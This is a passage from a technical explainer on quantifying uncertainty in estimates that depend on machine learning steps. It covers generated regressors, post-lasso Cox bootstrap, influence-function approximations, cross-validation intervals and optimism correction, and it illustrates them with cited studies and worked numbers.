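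Roughly, such a correction multiplies the uncertainty of the first model's parameters by how strongly the final coefficient responds to them. If a parameter has a standard error of 0.5, and raising it by 1 changes the final coefficient by 0.4, the first step contributes a standard error of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. When both steps use the same data, another term accounts for the correlation between their errors. The correction requires a first model whose parameters the data determine well, which rules out most neural networks. The easier fix, which Bellemare describes as commonly accepted, is to bootstrap the whole procedure, including the first step.

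Sometimes refitting the first step hardly changes the standard errors. In *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2026), a random forest predicts probabilities of success, which then enter a second regression. Retraining the forest in each of 500 bootstrap replications changed two standard errors by about 2% and 6%, in opposite directions. With 500 replications, chance alone moves a standard error by about 3%. In *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026), re-estimating every step for 9,491 students gave standard errors only 2–5% larger than those from the formulas. *Multilevel Regression Modeling of Covariance Matrix Outcomes* (2026) states that the first step can safely be kept fixed if its error becomes negligible relative to the error in the regression coefficients as the data grow. An analyst can get a rough idea of whether this holds by refitting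 the first model five or ten times and comparing how much the coefficient varies with the size of its standard error.

#### Errors that shift the interval

A model also makes separate mistakes on individual cases, and these move the centre of the interval. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, use an index of economic policy uncertainty as their example. The index is the share of a month's newspaper articles that contain certain terms, so it is a noisy count of an underlying rate. On average, a regression on the index finds the true effect multiplied by

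variance of the true rate / (variance of the true rate + variance of the counting noise)

If the true rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each month has 1,000 articles, the counting noise has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. This noise shrinks the estimated effect, on average, to about 4/4.9, or 0.82, of its true size. More articles per month would reduce this bias, but more months would not. If the standard error is a tenth of the true effect, the interval's centre is about 1.8 standard errors too low, and a 95% interval covers the effect only 55% of the time.

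Battaglia and colleagues prove that, when the measurement error is about as important as the sampling error, such intervals have the right width but the wrong centre. They therefore think the usual worry about standard errors is misplaced. This seems right for mistakes that a model makes independently on each case. But an error in the planner's network affects all trips together and changes with every retraining, so it widens the spread of the coefficient. Retraining the network in every resample would capture that spread, but each retrained network would still misread individual images, so the slope would stay too flat.

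Battaglia and colleagues propose two corrections. When the upstream model assigns labels, such as whether a job is remote, the analyst can estimate its false-positive rate from a smaller sample that people have also labelled, and subtract the resulting bias. Alternatively, the analyst can fit the upstream model and the regression together by maximum likelihood, which requires a probability model of the text or images and a lot of computation. The bias can matter even when the classifier is good. A language model labelled online job advertisements as remote or not with high accuracy, but when Battaglia and colleagues compared wages for the two groups within each occupation, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals.

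Problems also arise when the model predicts the outcome of the regression. Simulations in *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) estimated the effect of a yes-or-no variable on a noisy outcome. Boosted decision trees were trained to predict the outcome from 16 inputs, including that variable, and their predictions replaced the recorded outcomes. Although all predictions were for cases outside the training data, the trees understated the effect, whose true size was 1. The estimate was 0.28 too low on average with 500 cases and 0.10 too low with 5,000. The standard error shrank faster than the bias, so coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 8% to 0.3%. In a second design, the outcome was what remained after subtracting a prediction, and coverage fell from 83% to 58%.

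They also give a formula that separates a wrong width from a wrong centre:

coverage ≈ Φ(1.96λ − *b*) − Φ(−1.96λ − *b*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, λ is the reported standard error divided by the estimate's real standard deviation, and *b* is the bias in units of that standard deviation. For the planner, λ is 0.10/0.224 = 0.45 and *b* is 0, which gives the 62%. In the simulation with 500 cases, the absolute value of *b* was about 2.2, which alone would have left coverage near 40%. Observed coverage was 8%, so the intervals must also have been less than half as wide as they should have been. This is probably because predicted outcomes lack the noise of recorded ones, so the regression looks more precise than it is. *Identification Preserving Estimation with Nonparametric/Machine Learning Generated Conditioning Variables* (2026) instead reports estimates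 that have hardly any bias but whose intervals still cover too rarely.

Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas propose a correction that adds a weighted average of the held-out prediction errors to the estimating equation. The correction restored coverage to between 92% and 95% in both designs. In the first design, the corrected method amounts to using the recorded outcomes and ignoring the predictions, so the machine learning step provided no benefit there.

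#### When freezing is right

The planner's network might be replaced next year, in which case the interval should allow for retraining. But suppose a hospital has bought a risk score that nobody will retrain. The relevant coefficient describes how outcomes relate to this score, and retraining it in every resample would make the interval reflect scores that the hospital will never use. When the score is held fixed, the regression must use patients whose data were not used to train it.

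In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) randomly split the participants of an experiment in half and train any machine learning model on one half to predict who benefits most from the treatment. Without refitting the model, they use the other half to estimate, for example, the average benefit among the people it ranks highest. In large samples the confidence interval is valid even if the model is poor, because the interval is for the benefit in the groups that this model picks out.

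Each split produces a different model and therefore a different target, so a researcher who reports only one split might keep trying until one gives the expected answer. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the split many times and report the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits. If each interval has 95% coverage, the combined interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage. Each lower limit is too high 2.5% of the time. Their median can be too high only if at least half of them are, which happens at most 5% of the time because the share that are too high averages 2.5%. The upper limits add another 5%. *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized experiments"* (2025) suggests an alternative that essentially relies only on random assignment of the treatment, random sampling of participants and random splitting.

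### Keeping the selected predictors

An analyst can freeze a list of predictors, as the planner froze the network. Analysts commonly let the lasso choose the predictors, fit a model without a penalty to them, and bootstrap only that model. Two 2026 papers by the same statisticians test this routine for Cox regression, which relates predictors to the rate of events such as deaths. Cox regression can use censored patients, those who had not had the event when the study lost track of them.

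In the earlier paper, *Model-based bootstrap inference for Cox models after Lasso selection* (Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz, 2026), the lasso runs once. Each bootstrap sample keeps the patients' predictors and draws new event times from the fitted Cox model, and the refit always uses the predictors that the lasso originally selected. Schemet et al. prove that this works in large samples if the probability that the lasso finds exactly the right predictors approaches 1 and the nonzero coefficients are large enough to stand out against the penalty. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty, because selection adds no uncertainty if the selected predictors never change.

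In small samples, the list of selected predictors does change. The simulations used 30 to 250 patients and 10 or 20 candidate predictors, with 900 data sets per setting and a nominal coverage of 90%. In a representative setting with 10 candidates, percentile intervals for the predictors with real effects had average coverage of 62% with 50 patients and 82% with 250. With 20 candidates and 30% censoring, coverage for one coefficient was 29% with 30 patients and 71% with 100. Intervals from a model with the correct predictors, which an analyst would not know in practice, covered that coefficient 86% to 91% of the time, so most of the shortfall came from selection.

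The follow-up, *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz, 2026), repeats the lasso on each bootstrap sample. It covers 32 settings with 75 to 600 patients and 10 to 50 candidate predictors, again using 900 data sets per setting and 90% intervals.

| Method | Frozen steps | Average coverage | Settings with coverage below 80% | Average width |
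|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Selection and penalty | 68.0% | 29 | 0.344 |
| Bootstrap of the ordinary model | Selection and penalty | 72.1% | 28 | 0.372 |
| Bootstrap repeating the lasso | Penalty | 86.6% | 0 | 0.428 |
| Bootstrap repeating the lasso and the choice of penalty | None | 88.8% | 1 | 0.492 |

Most of the gain came from repeating the selection. Choosing the penalty again by cross-validation added about two points of coverage and made the intervals 15% wider.

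Keeping the selected predictors fixed across resamples gives poor coverage because the lasso tends to select a useless predictor when its estimate is large. Suppose a predictor has a true coefficient of zero and the lasso selects it when its estimate is more than one standard error from zero, which happens in 32% of samples. A 90% interval contains zero when the estimate is within 1.645 standard errors of zero, so coverage among the selected cases is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 68%. More data do not change this if the threshold stays at one standard error. Repeating the lasso in each resample widens the interval to make up for the error but does not move its centre.

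In the simulations, the original lasso selected an average of 3.7 real predictors and 5.9 useless ones, and it found exactly the right set in only 2.1% of data sets. Exact recovery was rarer in larger samples, because cross-validation picks a penalty for good prediction and lets in more useless predictors. The central assumption of the earlier theorem therefore looks unrealistic when the penalty is chosen this way. With 50 uncorrelated candidates, the average number of useless predictors rose from 6.4 with 75 patients to 11.1 with 600. Coverage for them fell from 94% to 77%, even though the bootstrap repeated both the lasso and the choice of penalty.

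The problem in these simulations lies mainly in choosing the predictors and estimating their coefficients from the same patients. The choice of target has little effect on average coverage, even though an ordinary model that omits a relevant predictor estimates a different coefficient for the others. In one example with two predictors, the coefficient of the first is 0.8 in the full model and about 0.95 when the second is missing. But when Schemet and colleagues also measured coverage for the coefficients of the selected model, average coverage changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. An analyst can keep the list of predictors fixed by selecting them on one half of the data and building ordinary intervals from the other half, but the intervals will be wider.

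In a breast cancer data set with 144 patients and 48 events (metastasis or death), the lasso selected four of 70 candidate genes. In 500 bootstrap samples generated from a model in which only those four genes matter, the lasso selected exactly the same four 0.6% of the time. It selected PRC1 in 78% of the samples and QSCN6L1 in 49%. The interval for IGFBP5.1, another of the four, ran from 0.08 to 0.56 with the selected genes held fixed and from −0.09 to 0.72 with the lasso repeated. IGFBP5.1 has a correlation of 0.98 with another candidate, so the lasso can probably select either one in place of the other.

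The method records a coefficient of zero whenever the lasso drops a gene, which can also make intervals narrower. For QSCN6L1, the interval with the gene list frozen was −0.07 to 0.47, and repeating the lasso at the same penalty narrowed it to −0.03 to 0.43. No theorem yet shows when the method is valid, and Schemet and colleagues present it as an empirical finding.

### Replacing refits with one-step approximations

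If the model is expensive to fit, the analyst can estimate where each refit would end up. At the solution of a smooth fit without a penalty, the cases' pulls on the coefficients cancel out. Giving some cases more weight upsets this balance, and the curvature of the loss shows how far the coefficients must move to restore it:

new coefficients ≈ original coefficients + H⁻¹ × sum of (*w*ᵢ − 1) *g*ᵢ

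Here *w*ᵢ is the new weight of case *i*, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of that case's log-likelihood (its score), and H is the curvature matrix for all the cases together. The influence of case *i* on the coefficients is H⁻¹*g*ᵢ. The analyst computes it once for every case, so each resample needs only a weighted sum of the influences. The score bootstrap and the multiplier bootstrap use random weights for this sum. The infinitesimal jackknife instead sums the squared influences to get the variance without resampling.

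In the earlier regression example with three rides, the approximation is accurate for small changes in the weights but not for large ones. The slope was 5 minutes per ten minutes of later departure, and the influences of the three rides on it are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With weights of 1.1, 1 and 0.9, the approximation gives 5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 4.9, and an exact refit gives 4.899. With weights of 0, 2 and 1, as in a bootstrap resample without the first ride, the approximation gives 5.5, while the exact slope is 8. Dropping the first ride removes a third of the data and most of the information about the slope, so the curvature changes a lot. With thousands of rides and few coefficients, a resample changes the curvature only slightly. As the number of rides grows, the approximation error shrinks faster than the spread of the refits, so it hardly affects the interval. Schemet and colleagues base the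 proof for their bootstrap on the same kind of expansion.

With many predictors, the approximation underestimates the variance. If the noise is equally strong everywhere and no case has unusual leverage, the infinitesimal jackknife gives a variance about (1 − *p*/*n*) times the true one, because it uses training residuals, which are too small. With one predictor per two cases, it gives half the true variance, whereas refitting on pairs resamples gives a variance three times too large. For the lasso, small changes in the weights never add or remove a predictor, so a one-step approximation also keeps the selection fixed.

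Neural networks violate most of the conditions. Training often stops before the gradient reaches zero, and the loss is nearly flat in many directions in weight space, which makes inverting H unreliable. The approximation also starts from a single trained network, so it doesn't capture how the result would vary with the random seed.

Jain and Bates used influence functions to approximate their bootstrap estimate with less computation. They trained one small image network on 6,000 handwritten digits and computed each digit's influence on the weights of the last two layers, treating the earlier layers as fixed. They added a small constant to the diagonal of the curvature matrix to make it invertible. They then drew bootstrap weights, obtained 100 approximate refits and calculated the mutual information of their predictions. They made the same calculation for predictions from dropout. The two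 estimates were correlated across test images, but those from influence functions were about a tenth as large.

Jain and Bates suspect that the approximation misses the randomness of training, but judging by their own measurements, this is probably only part of the explanation. With ensembles of ten networks (four for ImageNet), resampling accounted for about 17% of the total bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and 30% to 35% on the other three data sets, so leaving out training randomness would explain a factor of about 3 to 6. Only the larger CIFAR-10 ensembles described earlier, where the share was about a tenth, would fit a factor of ten. Freezing the earlier layers probably reduced the estimates further. Dropout is also a doubtful standard for comparison, because its spread depends on how many units it switches off, here half of them. A clearer test would compare the approximation with real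 refits that all start from the same weights, but Jain and Bates compared it only with dropout.

Jain and Bates ran a second experiment with a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts a network's output on a test image from the weights on the 50,000 training images. Its uncertainty estimates ranked the test images in much the same order as dropout's did but were again lower. They suggest the estimates may be lower because the datamodel compares the correct class only with the strongest competing class.

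### Restoring the missing variation

The most reliable fix is to repeat, in every resample, each step that learns from data, including fitting the upstream model and choosing the predictors and the penalty. If the upstream model has its own training data, the analyst resamples those separately, as *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* does. If a step uses cross-validation, all copies of a case must go into the same fold, as in *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates*. Besides the computing time, the main limitation is that refitting reproduces variation but does not remove the bias from misread images or predicted outcomes. It also has the same failures as the refitted bootstrap when there are many predictors or lasso coefficients near zero.

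When the upstream model is too expensive to retrain hundreds of times, the analyst can retrain it a few times and combine two kinds of variance. Donald Rubin developed the standard formula for data sets with missing values that the analyst fills in several times. With *M* versions of the upstream model,

total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

where *W* is the average of the squared standard errors within each version and *B* is the variance of the coefficient between versions. The 1/*M* allows for averaging over only a few versions.

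Suppose the planner trains five networks, each on its own bootstrap resample of the labelled images. Regressions on their outputs give coefficients of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.10. The average is 1.0, *W* is 0.01 and *B* is 0.04. The total variance is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.04 = 0.058, so the standard error is 0.24. Because five networks give only a rough estimate of *B*, Rubin's rules use a t multiplier, here about 2.5. The interval is 1.0 ± 0.6, about three times as wide as the ± 0.2 from one frozen network.

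The formula works only if the versions differ by as much as the upstream model's uncertainty:

- If the five networks differ only in their seeds, *B* misses the training-sample variability and overstates what the seeds contribute to the average coefficient.
- If the networks trained on random 80% splits, *B* needs the same rescaling as any other spread across splits.
- If every version also used a new resample of the trips, *B* already contains the regression's own sampling error, and adding *W* counts it twice.
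- If the same cases train the network and enter the regression, the errors of the two steps may be correlated, which the formula ignores.

*Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) gives a related rule for estimates that depend on how the analyst divided the data for cross-fitting. For each division, the rule adds the squared standard error to the squared distance between that estimate and the median estimate, then takes the square root. It reports the median of these results as the standard error. Applied to the planner's five coefficients, the rule gives 0.14, much less than the 0.24 from Rubin's rules. The smaller figure would be reasonable if the five coefficients came from arbitrary divisions of one data set, since the division does not matter in large samples. It would be too small for five networks trained on different resamples, because their differences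 reflect epistemic uncertainty about the network.

Both repairs require the coefficient to mean the same thing in every refit. *Multilevel Regression Modeling of Covariance Matrix Outcomes* holds its first step fixed partly to avoid matching the estimated directions across resamples. In a neural network, the seventh hidden unit of one training run usually doesn't correspond to the seventh unit of another, so averaging their coefficients is meaningless. The analyst can then freeze the network and report an interval for that network alone, or switch to a quantity that all the refits share, such as the predicted difference in duration between an empty bus and a full one.

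## Intervals on accuracy for one trained model and for a training procedure

Accuracy has the same meaning for every refit, so an analyst can report it for one trained network or for the procedure that produced it. A procedure's accuracy is the average accuracy of the networks it would produce from new training samples and new seeds. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic model needs an interval for that model's accuracy, whereas a researcher who claims that a new training method beats an old one needs an interval for the procedure's accuracy, because other people will use the method to train their own models.

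### Resampling the test set

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. To bootstrap an interval for this network's accuracy, the analyst draws 1,000 test images with replacement, recomputes the accuracy from the saved predictions without retraining, and repeats this a thousand times. For plain accuracy, the result agrees with the textbook standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, which gives 90% ± 1.9 points. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a simple formula and for test cases that depend on each other.

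In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) tested 16 published deepfake detectors, without retraining them, on short clips of real conversations. Most detectors gave the same real person a higher "fake" score when that person was silent. Clips from one person or one conversation are not independent, so the bootstrap resampled whole groups of linked people and sessions.

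These intervals are right for the published detectors, but they would not support a claim that every detector of the same design has this fault. Cascone and colleagues found that classifiers built on the same representations, with nearly identical benchmark scores, could differ a lot in how much they penalised silence.

Suppose that retraining the image network on a new sample with a new seed changes its true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The measured accuracy of 90% then has a standard error of √(0.95² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 points, as an estimate of the procedure's average accuracy. The interval of ± 1.9 points covers that average only about 70% of the time. With 100,000 test images, the interval would shrink to ± 0.2 points and its coverage of the average would fall to about 10%.

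Testing five such networks on the same 1,000 images would reduce the standard error to √(0.95² + 1.5²/5), or about 1.2 points. More networks reduce only the second term, and more test images reduce only the first.

### Five seeds against 2,996 images

Resampling the test images and retraining with new seeds can give very different intervals for the same quantity. Attribution methods score how much each pixel contributed to a network's prediction. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) compared two such methods on networks that estimate gaze direction in *Attribution Through the Decoder*. They blanked the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted direction moved. A larger movement suggests that the method found pixels the network relies on.

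They trained five networks that differed only in their seeds and used the same 2,996 images for all of them. On average, the new method moved the prediction 1.97° further than the old one. This advantage had a standard deviation of 0.47° across seeds, which gives a 95% t interval of ± 2.78 × 0.47/√5, or ± 0.58°. Averaging each image's result over the five networks and then resampling the images gave an interval of ± 0.10°, about one-sixth as wide.

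When the methods blank 10% of the pixels, both intervals exclude zero, so the choice of interval doesn't change the conclusion. At 80%, the new method did worse by 0.48°, and the two intervals lead to different conclusions. The image interval runs from −0.53° to −0.42°, which excludes zero, but the seed interval runs from about −1.65° to 0.69°, and the new method did better on one of the five networks. Testing on more images would have narrowed the image interval without showing whether the new method is worse across seeds.

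Reporting results from only one network would also have been misleading. Averaged over all the blanking levels, the new method's advantage was 23% on the first network trained and ranged from 5.2% to 22.5% on the five later ones.

Neither interval includes variation between training samples or between people, because all five networks trained on the same data and all the images show one person. The factor of six describes a gap between two attribution methods, and it could be quite different for accuracy.

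*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), for instance, reports that training seeds and the choice of test sentences were about equally important sources of variation for a sentence model of ancient languages. Across three seeds, the standard deviations of the test scores were 0.013 to 0.029, similar to the half-widths of the intervals from resampling sentences. However, the half-width of a 95% interval is about two standard errors, so if the two numbers are equal, seeds contribute about four times as much variance to one model's score as the choice of sentences does. Three seeds also give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the true value could be half or six times the estimate.

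### Resampling the training set as well

In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) bootstrapped the test set and the training set separately. They fine-tuned existing language models, meaning they trained them further, on the career histories of American workers to predict a worker's next job. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely jobs the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

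The test-set bootstrap drew workers with replacement 100 times and kept all of each worker's years together. The training-set bootstrap drew 12 resamples of the training data, fine-tuned a new model on each, and tested every model on the full test set. The fine-tuning service shuffled the data differently each time, so the variation among these models also includes training randomness. The table shows the results on the largest survey.

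| Model size (parameters) | Training data | Average perplexity | Standard deviation over 12 refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Three surveys | 8.373 | 0.051 |
| 13 billion | Largest survey only | 8.458 | 0.021 |
| 7 billion | Largest survey only | 8.492 | 0.034 |

The training-set bootstrap gave less uncertainty than the test-set bootstrap for the perplexity of a single model, but training mattered relatively more for the difference between two models. A likely reason is that a test set with many unpredictable careers raises the perplexity of both models, so most of this effect cancels in the difference, while variation from training cancels much less. The difference between the first two rows is 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.055 over the refits. Independent training errors in the two models would give the same standard deviation, since √(0.051² + 0.021²) is also 0.055.

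If the differences follow a bell curve, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations means a new pair of fine-tuned models would come out in the opposite order about 6% of the time. For the last two rows, the difference is 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.029, and the chance of a reversal is about 12%. Athey and colleagues used only the test-set bootstrap in their main results because repeated fine-tuning cost too much. This is understandable, but leaving out the variation between fine-tuning runs matters most when comparing models.

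### Why scores from overlapping splits are correlated

In 2021, deep learning researchers usually reported variation by training a few networks with different starting weights and averaging their scores. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) tested this practice in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* on five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. They varied one source of variation at a time, with 200 runs for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance in the scores. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter selection caused about as much as changing the starting weights.

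This is consistent with Jain and Bates's finding that seeds mattered more than the sample, because they compared predictions for the same test cases. Bouthillier and colleagues tested each network on the examples its resample had left out, so the test set changed along with the training set. The size of the test set alone roughly explained the spread they found.

They also showed why many runs on one split are worth so little. If each score has variance V and any two scores have a correlation of ρ, then

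variance of the average of *k* scores = V/*k* + ρV × (*k* − 1)/*k*

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 scores has a variance of about 0.5V, about the same as the average of two independent runs. In their experiments, averaging 100 runs that changed only the starting weights was at best as precise as averaging two runs that repeated everything. Changing the data split and all the other random choices, but tuning the hyperparameters only once, was as precise as 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. This took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the tuning was repeated every time.

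The same formula applies to random splits. Suppose an analyst divides 500 patients 80/20 ten times, trains and tests a model on each split, and gets scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their average would be 2 × √0.1, or 0.63 points. But they are not independent, because on average any two test sets share a fifth of their patients and any two training sets share four fifths.

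Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a simple correction in 2003. It replaces 1/*k* with

1/*k* + (test cases / training cases)

For ten 80/20 splits, the correction replaces 0.1 with 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. This makes the standard error √3.5 ≈ 1.87 times as large, or 1.18 points in the example. If the correction is right, the uncorrected 95% t interval has only about 74% coverage. A hundred splits would lower the uncorrected standard error to 0.2 points, but the corrected one only to 1.02.

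The 0.25 comes from assuming that two scores have a correlation of 0.2, the share of test cases they have in common. If each score has variance V, the average of *k* scores has variance V × (0.2 + 0.8/*k*). The observed variance among the scores averages only 0.8V, because whatever they share moves them all together. Dividing the variance of the average by 0.8V gives 1/*k* + 0.25.

The correction is exact if training makes no difference to accuracy. If every model is right for 90% of patients, a score on 100 patients has a standard deviation of 3 points, so V is 9 and the observed variance averages 7.2. With unlimited splits, the corrected variance is 7.2 × 0.25 = 1.8. This gives a standard error of 1.34 points, the same as for an accuracy measured once on all 500 patients, 3/√5. The rescaling for predictions and coefficients uses a different factor because those quantities don't depend on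 a changing test set.

When training does matter, the shared training patients can add correlation that the formula ignores. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) object in *Cross-validation* that this kind of correction uses the sample sizes but doesn't measure how strongly the errors vary together. It is still much better than no correction, and it adds almost no computation.

### What cross-validation estimates

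Cross-validation needs no separate test set. The analyst then usually fits a final model to all the data and reports the cross-validated error as that model's error. But that error comes from testing the models fitted in each fold, not the final model.

Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary least squares with normal noise of constant variance, the cross-validated error contains no information about whether the final model is better or worse than usual for its predictor values. The final model's true error depends on how far its coefficients are from the right ones, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, which are independent of the fitted coefficients in this setting. If the commuter's twenty rides happened to produce an unusually bad line, we could not detect that from the cross-validated error.

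In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 90 cases and ten predictors. The cross-validated error averaged 0.859, close to the final models' average true error of 0.851, but the two errors were almost independent across data sets.

Cross-validation is therefore a better estimate of the procedure's average error than of the final model's error. The difference becomes negligible as the data grow if the number of predictors stays fixed. Bates and colleagues also found that cross-validation tracks the final model's error weakly when the model has a penalty.

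With a separate test set, the interval for one trained model's accuracy is narrower than the interval for the training procedure's average accuracy, because the test directly measures how well that model turned out. With cross-validation in the linear model, the order reverses, and the interval for the final model has to be wider than the one for the average because how well that model turned out is an additional unknown.

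### Coverage of cross-validation intervals

The half-width of the usual interval is the standard deviation of all *n* held-out errors divided by √*n* and multiplied by 1.96, or by 1.645 for 90% coverage. This assumes the errors are independent, but errors in the same fold come from the same model, and errors in different folds come from models that share most of their training data. Each case also helps to train the models that predict cases in other folds.

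In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a penalised logistic regression to 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, of which four mattered. The 90% intervals missed 31% of the time. The true variance of the cross-validated error was 2.65 times the estimate, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A correlation of only 0.019 between every pair of errors would produce this variance ratio, because each error would be correlated with 89 others.

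No formula can repair this from a single run of cross-validation, because Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimate of the variance exists in that case. Bates and colleagues instead use nested cross-validation, which checks how wrong cross-validation is on parts of the data. With ten folds it works like this:

1. Hold out one fold and run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine.
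2. Fit a model to all nine folds together and measure its average error on the held-out fold.
3. Square the difference between the two results. It contains the mistake that cross-validation made and the chance variation in the held-out fold.
4. Estimate that chance variation, which is the variance of the held-out errors divided by their number, and subtract it.
5. Average over all ten folds and over many random divisions into folds.

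After a small adjustment for sample size, the square root of the result replaces the usual standard error. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the final model's true error. The second row repeats the earlier simulation, with a slightly different result.

| Model and data | Usual interval misses | Nested interval misses | Width, nested ÷ usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 predictors | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
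| Penalised logistic, 90 cases, 1,000 predictors | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Penalised logistic, 200 cases, 1,000 predictors | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Lasso, 50 cases, 500 predictors | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Lasso, 100 cases, 500 predictors | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

The nested intervals have miscoverage much closer to the intended 10%, though not exactly 10%. For ordinary least squares with 20 predictors, the usual intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 cases. For nested cross-validation, Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions with 100 fits each, and the resulting 20,000 fits would be infeasible for large networks.

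The nested interval is for the accuracy of the final model, even though cross-validation better estimates the average accuracy across training sets. Bates and colleagues chose this target because they knew how to estimate the error for it. Cai and colleagues target the average instead by bootstrapping the whole cross-validation procedure. To keep copies of a case from landing in both the training and test parts, they divide the original cases first and then apply the bootstrap weights. They run only 10 to 20 random divisions per resample and subtract the variance due to the divisions, much as the nested design for networks subtracts leftover seed noise. This takes about 8,000 fits instead of 80,000.

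### Correcting accuracy measured on the training data

Medical researchers often test a model on the same patients they used to fit it, then correct for optimism, the amount by which this overstates the model's performance. They refit the model to a bootstrap resample and measure its performance on both that resample and the original patients. The average gap over many resamples estimates the optimism, which they subtract from the original model's measured performance. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model with 17 predictors for 2,188 heart-attack patients, of whom 135 died within 30 days. The model's AUROC was 0.832 before the correction and 0.811 after it.

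The two-stage bootstrap, an existing method, repeats the entire correction on every resample and takes the percentiles of the corrected values. Takano and colleagues show that this reproduces the variation relevant to the procedure's average performance. For the final model, they propose taking the gap between each refit's score on its resample and its score on the original patients, and subtracting it from the original uncorrected performance. If the uncorrected performance is 0.832 and a refit scores 0.850 on its resample and 0.825 on the original patients, the resample contributes 0.832 − 0.025 = 0.807. The percentiles of these values form the interval. A more accurate version also re-estimates the optimism inside every resample, which took 100 further refits for each of 1,000 resamples.

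The two targets differ most for calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual ones. The calibration slope is 1 if the predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. An unpenalised logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data, so the corrected slope hardly varies between resamples and the two-stage interval has almost no width.

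For the heart-attack model, the two-stage interval for the slope was 0.877 to 0.924, and the more accurate interval for the final model was 0.755 to 1.053. The first would lead a reader to conclude that this model's predictions are certainly too extreme, but the second includes 1, the slope of a well-calibrated model. The narrow interval is doubtful even for the average slope, because part of its width can come from using a limited number of inner resamples.

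In simulations with 40 events per predictor, the two-stage 95% intervals contained the final model's calibration measures only 15% to 20% of the time. Their coverage generally fell as the data grew. The more accurate intervals covered the calibration slope and intercept 93% to 96% of the time, and the simpler ones 90% to 95%. For AUROC, the methods had similar coverage when there were many events per predictor, but the simpler intervals were too narrow when there were few. These simulations used only unpenalised logistic regression, so they provide little evidence about networks.

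### Which interval to report

The choice follows from the claim and from whether the analyst has a separate test set:

| Claim | Separate test set | No separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model is this accurate | Keep the model fixed and resample independent test units | Nested cross-validation, or an optimism-corrected interval for the final model |
| Models trained this way are this accurate on average | Refit on new training resamples with new seeds, and resample the test units too | Bootstrap the whole of cross-validation, or use random splits with the Nadeau–Bengio correction |
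| Method A trains better models than method B | Do the same for the difference, with both methods on the same resamples and test units | Do the same for the difference, with both methods on the same splits |

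## Why deep networks make uncertainty hard to measure and to check

An analyst can refit a regression on a thousand resamples in seconds, and each coefficient means the same thing in every refit. A deep network may take days or months to train, and its weights don't correspond to those of another trained network. Even when an analyst has several trained networks, their predictions can agree for reasons that have little to do with how much the networks have learned.

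### Weights without a fixed identity

Suppose a small network predicts bus durations from two hidden units, giving one a weight of 3 and the other a weight of −1. Another training run might learn the same two units in the opposite order. The weight on the first unit is now −1 instead of 3, but the network makes the same prediction for every departure time. If half of all refits end up in each order, a percentile interval for the first weight runs from −1 to 3, and its average is 1, a value that no refit has. The interval would be the same even if the data fully determined every prediction.

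Fifty hidden units in a layer can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing the network's predictions. If the units use the tanh function, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the predictions unchanged, which raises the number of equivalent networks to about 3 × 10⁷⁹. Other common units return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the predictions either. Without a penalty on the weights, the loss is therefore constant along a curve of weight settings, and more data cannot determine where on that curve the network lies.

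Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) that this undermines the usual large-sample theory, in which variances shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. An interval is still meaningful for a prediction, or for the difference between two predictions. Checks on the computation are also still meaningful when they compare predictions. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues sampled plausible weights for a network with 50 tanh units in four separate runs. They tested whether the runs agreed by comparing the resulting functions at every test point instead of the weights.

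### Members that share a pretrained model

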